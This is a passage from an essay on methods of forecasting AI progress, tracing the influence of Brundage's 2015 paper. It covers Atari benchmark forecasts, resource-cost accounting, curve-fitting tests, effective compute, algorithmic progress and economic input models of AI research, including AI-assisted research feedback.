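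Another of his lessons, that all his errors overestimated progress, holds up either way. Brundage noted that this was partly built in, because a forecast such as "above 120%" has no upper limit and so can't turn out too low. He also thought he had deferred too much to a few optimistic experts on speech recognition and Montezuma's Revenge, and planned to seek out more sceptics. At least some of the error was about timing, since DeepMind announced a program in 2020 that beat the human baseline on all 57 games (Grace 2020, *Atari early*).

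### Counting what a result costs

Later in 2018 Brundage and five other researchers proposed a way to deal with the problem Bellemare had raised. Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, list eight resources that an AI system may need: data, knowledge, software, hardware, human manipulation, computation, network facilities and time. They then weigh performance against all of these. In the simplest case, a system's utility to a particular user is

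*U* = *B*(*ψ*) − Σ *C*ₓ(*r*ₓ)

where *B*(*ψ*) is the benefit the user gets from performance *ψ*, and *C*ₓ(*r*ₓ) is the cost of using an amount *r*ₓ of resource *x*.

Suppose, with invented prices, that training Rainbow costs $500 and training Ape-X costs $5,000. A hobbyist who values each percentage point of the median at $10 gains $1,730 from Rainbow and loses $660 on Ape-X. A company that values each point at $100 gains $21,800 from Rainbow and $38,400 from Ape-X. Rainbow is therefore the better program for the hobbyist, and Ape-X is better for the company.

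When users differ like this, or their preferences are unknown, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues use the Pareto front. A system is on the front if no other system is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. A new system counts as progress if it extends the front somewhere that at least one group of users cares about. If score and compute are the only dimensions, neither Rainbow nor Ape-X excludes the other from the front.

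They try this out on DeepMind's series of Go programs, comparing them on playing strength, compute, and human input, which they measure by the rating of the players a program learned from. AlphaGo Fan, the first version, is not on the front because AlphaGo Zero is stronger, needs less compute and learned without human games. The front consists of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Lee, the version that played the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Lee must be on it because it needs less compute than AlphaGo Zero, which is better on the other two dimensions.

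AlphaZero, the last in the series, is not on the front, although many people considered it a breakthrough. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues explain that its merit is generality, because the same method also mastered chess and shogi. None of the three dimensions measures this. Their fuller accounting could account for generality by adding up the resources a system requires over all its uses. A general method may take more resources to develop but fewer to adapt to each new task, so the extra development resources matter less as the number of tasks grows.

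All this requires developers to disclose what they used, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found that most didn't. Of the 20 Atari systems they checked, 19 reported performance in full, but only three fully reported computation, two reported software, and none described its hardware. For many systems, they had to estimate computing time from similar work. A forecaster in 2016 who wanted to plot Atari scores at constant compute would have had to guess many of the compute figures.

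### Choosing a curve by testing it

Brundage also chose his curves by eye. In January 2017 he suggested that later forecasters add error bars based on how much past rates of progress had varied. Forecasters can also test which kind of curve predicts best, as Jean-Stanislas Denain and Alexander Barry did in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026).

They fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to only the early data, measured how far its predictions were from later results, then added one more data point and repeated the process. Their main measure was the error over the following six months. This method is close to the hindcasting that Nagy and colleagues had done with technology costs.

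Denain and Barry applied the test to four measures of AI capability: Epoch's Capabilities Index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, an index from WeirdML, and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes in half of its attempts. They found strong evidence that progress had sped up on all but WeirdML. The best predictor for those three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started with a jump and rose two to three times as fast as the other.

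A single straight line did best for WeirdML. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and no outside tools, and Denain and Barry suggest that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. They also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the change. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so the speed-up may not extend to other work.

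Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test can rule out a steady trend on those three measures but can't determine the growth rate. The winning pair of lines is also of limited use for forecasting, because it depends on knowing which models are reasoning models, and nobody could have drawn the second line before the first such models came out in 2024. Brundage's Atari graph had the same limitation with Ape-X.

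### How forecasters did on 2025

People can still forecast benchmarks quite well over a single year. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* (January 2026), Anson Ho compared the median forecasts of 421 people with what happened in 2025. The forecasters were mostly early in their careers with some experience of AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

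| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
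| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Some of these forecasts were less bold than the starting scores suggest, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to 71.7% while the survey was still open. The group was still close on most benchmarks and, unlike Brundage, didn't tend to overestimate the scores.

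The group did worse on effects outside the benchmarks. Many forecasters assumed that revenue would keep growing two to three times a year. The starting figure was also out of date, but Ho calculates that tripling the right one would still have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold. The group also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. Three of those questions were resolved by the end of the year, all as yes. The median probabilities were 60%, 30% and 65%, for a Brier score of 0.26. That is no better than chance, though three questions are a very small sample.

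### Tasks without a trend

Ege Erdil, a former Epoch researcher, raises a more basic objection to this kind of forecasting in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025). He accepts that trends are often the more reliable guide for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level. But he expects most future economic gains to come from tasks AI can't yet do at all, which have no trend to extend. People who forecast from current abilities therefore tend to imagine better versions of current systems and underestimate what comes next.

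One of his examples is a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could and couldn't do. The table doesn't include answering questions, generating images, programming or mathematics, all of which were prominent AI abilities by 2025.

For such tasks Erdil would reason from the human brain, which shows that the tasks are possible and roughly what they require. He thinks developers already have enough computing power and, for most tasks, enough data to match it, but lack a good enough learning algorithm. Evolution found one using at most about 10⁴⁵ calculations. Erdil assumes that people have so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰, that this total will grow a thousandfold by 2030, and that the number needed is equally likely to fall in any tenfold step between the current total and 10⁴⁵. Starting from 10³⁰, there are 15 such steps and developers will cover three of them, which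 gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm. He halves this to allow for errors in the model and gets a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, then argues that the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can also make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

This is an explicit model of the kind Brundage asked for, so a critic can see exactly which assumptions to dispute. The weakest is probably that every tenfold step is equally likely, since its only support is that we don't know which steps are more likely. The forecast is also much harder to score than one for next December. A 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030 is compatible with either outcome.

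Erdil is concerned with forecasts more than a few years ahead, so Brundage's record isn't evidence against Erdil's view. In 2017 Brundage expected too much of abilities that were just emerging, such as transfer learning, but he was forecasting one year ahead and had no trend data for them.

Paid remote work fits Erdil's argument better. In March 2025 he wrote that there was no good benchmark for it, and that current systems would do so badly on one that a straight-line extrapolation might put success decades away. The Remote Labor Index came out that October with only one round of results, so nobody could have forecast its rise from 2.5% to 41.3% from its own history at launch.

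## Explaining progress by its inputs, and the paper's influence

The Atari curve left out the hardware used to achieve Ape-X's score. In his 2015 paper, Brundage wanted models to include hardware as a separate variable, and he described four ways it combines with software.

Most simply, faster hardware lets developers get better results from an existing algorithm. They can train a neural network with more parameters (the numbers it adjusts as it learns) on more data in a reasonable time, and the larger network can do harder tasks. Software can also let developers use more hardware at once. Brundage's examples are DistBelief, which made large computing clusters usable for training neural networks, and Gorila, which did the same for programs like DQN.

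Hardware and software both affect speed, too, since either a more efficient algorithm or a faster machine finishes a job sooner. Finally, faster hardware lets researchers run more experiments, and more varied ones, so they find better algorithms sooner.

If chips doubled in speed once and then stopped improving, existing programs would get a single boost, but researchers could run twice as many experiments every year from then on. A model that leaves out this lasting effect on experiments will overstate how much of the progress came from researchers rather than hardware.

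Experiments now take up most of the computing power at some companies. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going into experiments and other training that didn't directly shape a public product.

### How much algorithms contribute

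Brundage's one figure for the balance between hardware and software comes from a 2013 comparison by Katja Grace, now at AI Impacts, a nonprofit that studies the future of AI. Brundage reports that, across the six domains she studied, algorithmic progress contributed about 50–100% as much to performance as hardware progress did. For example, if better hardware had doubled performance four times, better algorithms would have doubled it another two to four times.

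Researchers now often express both in a common unit, effective compute:

*E* = *G* × *T*

Here *T* is physical compute and *G* is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), Epoch's model of how AI automation affects the economy, gives the example of programs that solve logic problems. If these have become 300 times more efficient since the 1990s, one unit of compute today is worth 300 units of 1990s compute.

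Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* relays figures for AI training that John Crox took from Epoch to check older forecasts. Compute grew 3.6 times a year, and its efficiency grew 3.0 times. On a logarithmic scale, which counts doublings, algorithms contributed about 86% as much as compute:

log 3.0 / log 3.6 ≈ 0.86

This is within Grace's range, but the comparison is loose because Grace compared algorithmic progress with hardware progress, whereas the 3.6 also includes bigger budgets and longer training runs. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) report in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* that calculation per dollar has doubled only about every two years. Efficiency that triples every year therefore contributes about three times as much as cheaper hardware.

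Newer estimates don't settle how much algorithms contribute relative to compute. For pretraining, the initial stage of training a language model, Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate that algorithmic progress amounts to a factor of 3 a year. For the whole development process, they list a 2025 estimate of 3.5 and a February 2026 estimate of 10 by Epoch's Anson Ho. They put the growth of training compute at a factor of 4–5 a year. If it is 4.5, algorithms contribute between 73% and 153% as much as compute. Developers could narrow this range by publishing the training compute of their recent models, since outside estimates for models after 2024 are uncertain.

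A mistake about algorithmic progress alone can make a forecast badly wrong. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated that effective compute would be sufficient for human-level AI in the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra was close on spending and on the price of compute but assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch puts the figure at 200%. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, which over five years compounds to a 140,000-fold increase instead of a 600-fold one. When Crox put Epoch's figures into a 2023 update of Cotra's model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

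Cotra had decided not to examine Grace's 2013 study closely, because it mostly predated the deep learning boom and covered few machine-learning tasks. A closer look probably wouldn't have helped. A colleague who knew the results thought they implied that the compute needed for a fixed task halved every 13 to 36 months, an improvement of 26–90% a year.

### Scale and data

Multiplying *G* by *T* assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence against this from Gundlach and colleagues, who found that pretraining efficiency improved about 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier. To show why it matters, they consider an extreme case in which capability *C* is

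*C* = min(*G*, *T*) × *T*

Suppose *T* is 100. Raising *G* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing without more computers. If *T* then doubles to 200, capability rises to 40,000. Asking what share of that increase came from hardware makes little sense, because the better algorithms added nothing without it. Brundage made a similar point about DistBelief and Gorila, though he didn't put it in a formula.

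Effective compute also treats all efficiency gains as equivalent. Developers can use a strong model to train a much cheaper one with similar abilities, and *GATE* points out that this does more to lower the cost of existing abilities than to create new ones.

Data, another of Brundage's inputs, is harder to account for. *GATE* leaves it out, and Erdil and colleagues count this among the model's main limitations. Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the improvement that compute doesn't explain, so their estimates can include gains from better data.

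Better data may account for a large part of estimated algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering of pretraining text and more spending on material for later stages of training. Ho and colleagues argue that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, so a shortage of data needn't hold AI back. Estimates of what laboratories spend on data might help decide between these views, but hardly any exist.

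### Researchers as an input

Brundage also wanted to measure the human effort that goes into finding new algorithms. One metric he cites is quality-adjusted research years, which counts the years spent on research but gives more weight to better work. Funding is a simpler substitute, and researchers had already used it to study progress in clean energy.

Douglas and Verstyuk built a model with both people and computers in it:

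*Y* = *A* · *K*^0.2 · *L*^0.8

*Y* is the output of AI research, *K* the stock of computing power, *L* the number of researchers and *A* their productivity. They estimated *K* by dividing US investment in computers by the price of computing and allowing for depreciation. They measured *L* as the number of Americans working as computer scientists and systems analysts. They compared the results with papers, patents, chess ratings, two benchmarks and their own index, which combines 8,858 task-dataset pairs.

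They based the exponents on shares of income rather than fitting them to this history. Under standard economic assumptions, an input's exponent equals its share of income, and pay accounted for about 80% of the value added by American research and development firms in 2017. Doubling the number of researchers therefore raises output by 74%, while doubling computing power raises it by 15%.

If computing power doubles every two years and nothing else changes, output doubles every ten. Papers and patents did double about every ten years over the full period. But the number of computer scientists also grew, and with an exponent of 0.8 this should have made output grow noticeably faster, so the model fits less well than the matching doubling times suggest. Papers and patents were mostly above the model's values in the early decades and below them in the last decade.

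Benchmark measures doubled much faster, every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI's share of all computing has risen, whereas their model holds it constant. The compute used to train leading models doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2022. If all AI computing grew that fast, an exponent of 0.2 would double output every 2.5 years, which roughly matches the benchmarks.

The exponent could also be wrong for AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up only about a third of the cost of developing leading models. By the same reasoning about income shares, computing would then have an exponent of about two thirds, and output would double every three years even if computing power doubled only every two years. Either correction alone would explain the benchmarks, but with both, output would double every nine months.

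AI researchers don't seem to give labour so much weight. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on a survey of 2,778 of them that AI Impacts ran in late 2023. One question asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with only half as much of a given input. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it the least. In Douglas and Verstyuk's formula, by contrast, halving the number of researchers cuts output by 43%, while halving computing power cuts it by 13%.

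The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. An input with a small exponent can still account for most of the growth if it increases fast enough. Even with an exponent of 0.2, twenty doublings of AI compute in a decade would double output four times, while one doubling of the workforce would not quite double it. The survey answers are also weak evidence. The inputs overlap, since funding pays for researchers and researchers produce algorithms. Grace and colleagues also saw so many answers of 0% and 100% that they suspected some people had misunderstood the question. Respondents thought all five inputs had mattered substantially, including funding and work on datasets.

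### When AI does some of the research

Brundage assumed that people would be responsible for AI progress for the foreseeable future, and counting research years made sense on that assumption. AI systems now do part of the research, so research effort is partly a result of earlier progress.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would make progress accelerate without any growth in staff or compute. They multiply three elasticities: the return to research effort, the effect of more capable AI on research effort, and the effect of better algorithms on capability. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates if the product is greater than 1.

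They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For capability they use the exponential of Epoch's Capabilities Index, which gives an elasticity of about 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. The remaining quantity then has to exceed 1/6.5, or 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index must raise research effort by about 15%.

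Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Anthropic's engineers had reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and the estimate spreads this increase over the 16 points that Claude models had gained since February 2025. They think the engineers' figure is probably too high, which would put the threshold further away. But they also expect the effect of each point to grow, so an average over the period may understate the current effect.

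They also suggest a way to count AI researchers that resembles quality-adjusted research years. The effective number is *K* × *C*^γ, where *K* is now the compute used to run AI models for research, *C* is the models' capability and γ measures how far capability can replace numbers. The effect of capability on research effort is then γ times the share of the research budget spent on running the models. Older estimates imply γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI models to reach the 15% threshold, and no company has published the share it spends.

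Direct tests of AI models as researchers give mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally do better on optimisation problems than people who are given 8 to 40 hours, but solve few complex debugging problems. These results are hard to put on a common scale, and benchmark questions differ from the problems that arise in training a real language model.

AI models' research judgement seems to be improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of decisions in AI research, in which its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. They also cite Si and colleagues, who found that AI-generated research ideas got high ratings compared with human ones. But Trehan and Chopra looked at four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both taste and execution.

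Modellers now need different data from what Brundage had in mind. He proposed combining the historical record of AI performance with publication counts, funding trends and consumer surveys, most of which outsiders can collect. Much of the data Cunningham and colleagues want is held inside a few companies, including the number of researchers as distinct from other staff, total research spending over time, and the compute used for experiments and for running AI models. They would also like companies to give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. Since this would be expensive, they suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

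### The paper's influence

*Forecasting AI Progress*, the 2020 research agenda, is the clearest sign that other researchers took up the paper. It cites Brundage for methods of modelling AI progress and says that models with several inputs, like the one he proposed, are of interest. It also describes modelling, which he had called for more than four years earlier, as a goal that "has seen few efforts".

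Twelve of the experts behind the agenda rated research questions from 1 to 5, though not everyone rated every question. "How can we model AI progress?" averaged 3.76 for importance and 3.21 for feasibility, both slightly below the average for all questions. The question of how best to validate forecasts averaged highest for importance, at 4.62.

Brundage's work on data is easier to trace. He and Jack Clark, who writes the newsletter *Import AI*, collected measurements of AI progress. In *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, Eckersley and Nasser (2017) say this collection helped inspire their project at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and that they merged its data into the project. They credit Grace's 2013 study in the same way, and thank both Brundage and Grace for their help. The project organised results by problem, metric and measurement, with graphs for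 tasks from Atari games to translation.

AI Impacts' *AI performance trends* in turn names the foundation as one of two sources of benchmark data, so some of Brundage's data probably reached later researchers. However, the foundation's project was active only in 2017. The other source, Papers with Code, is much larger, and Douglas and Verstyuk used it for their index.

AI Impacts did not necessarily get its programme from Brundage, since it was already publishing when he wrote the paper. Brundage cites its review of AI timeline surveys and Grace's 2013 study, and thanks Grace for comments, so the clearest influence in this case was Grace's on Brundage.

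There is no sign that Brundage's paper directly influenced the later input models. Douglas and Verstyuk complain, much as Brundage had, that earlier research lacked a good overall measure of AI progress and ignored labour, but they don't cite him. Cunningham and colleagues don't cite him either, nor do Erdil and colleagues in *GATE*. Both groups build on economists' models of growth, in which research effort produces new ideas, and on forecasts based on compute, such as Cotra's. Economists were asking how inputs produce technical progress long before 2015, so the later modellers could easily have arrived at Brundage's questions without reading him.
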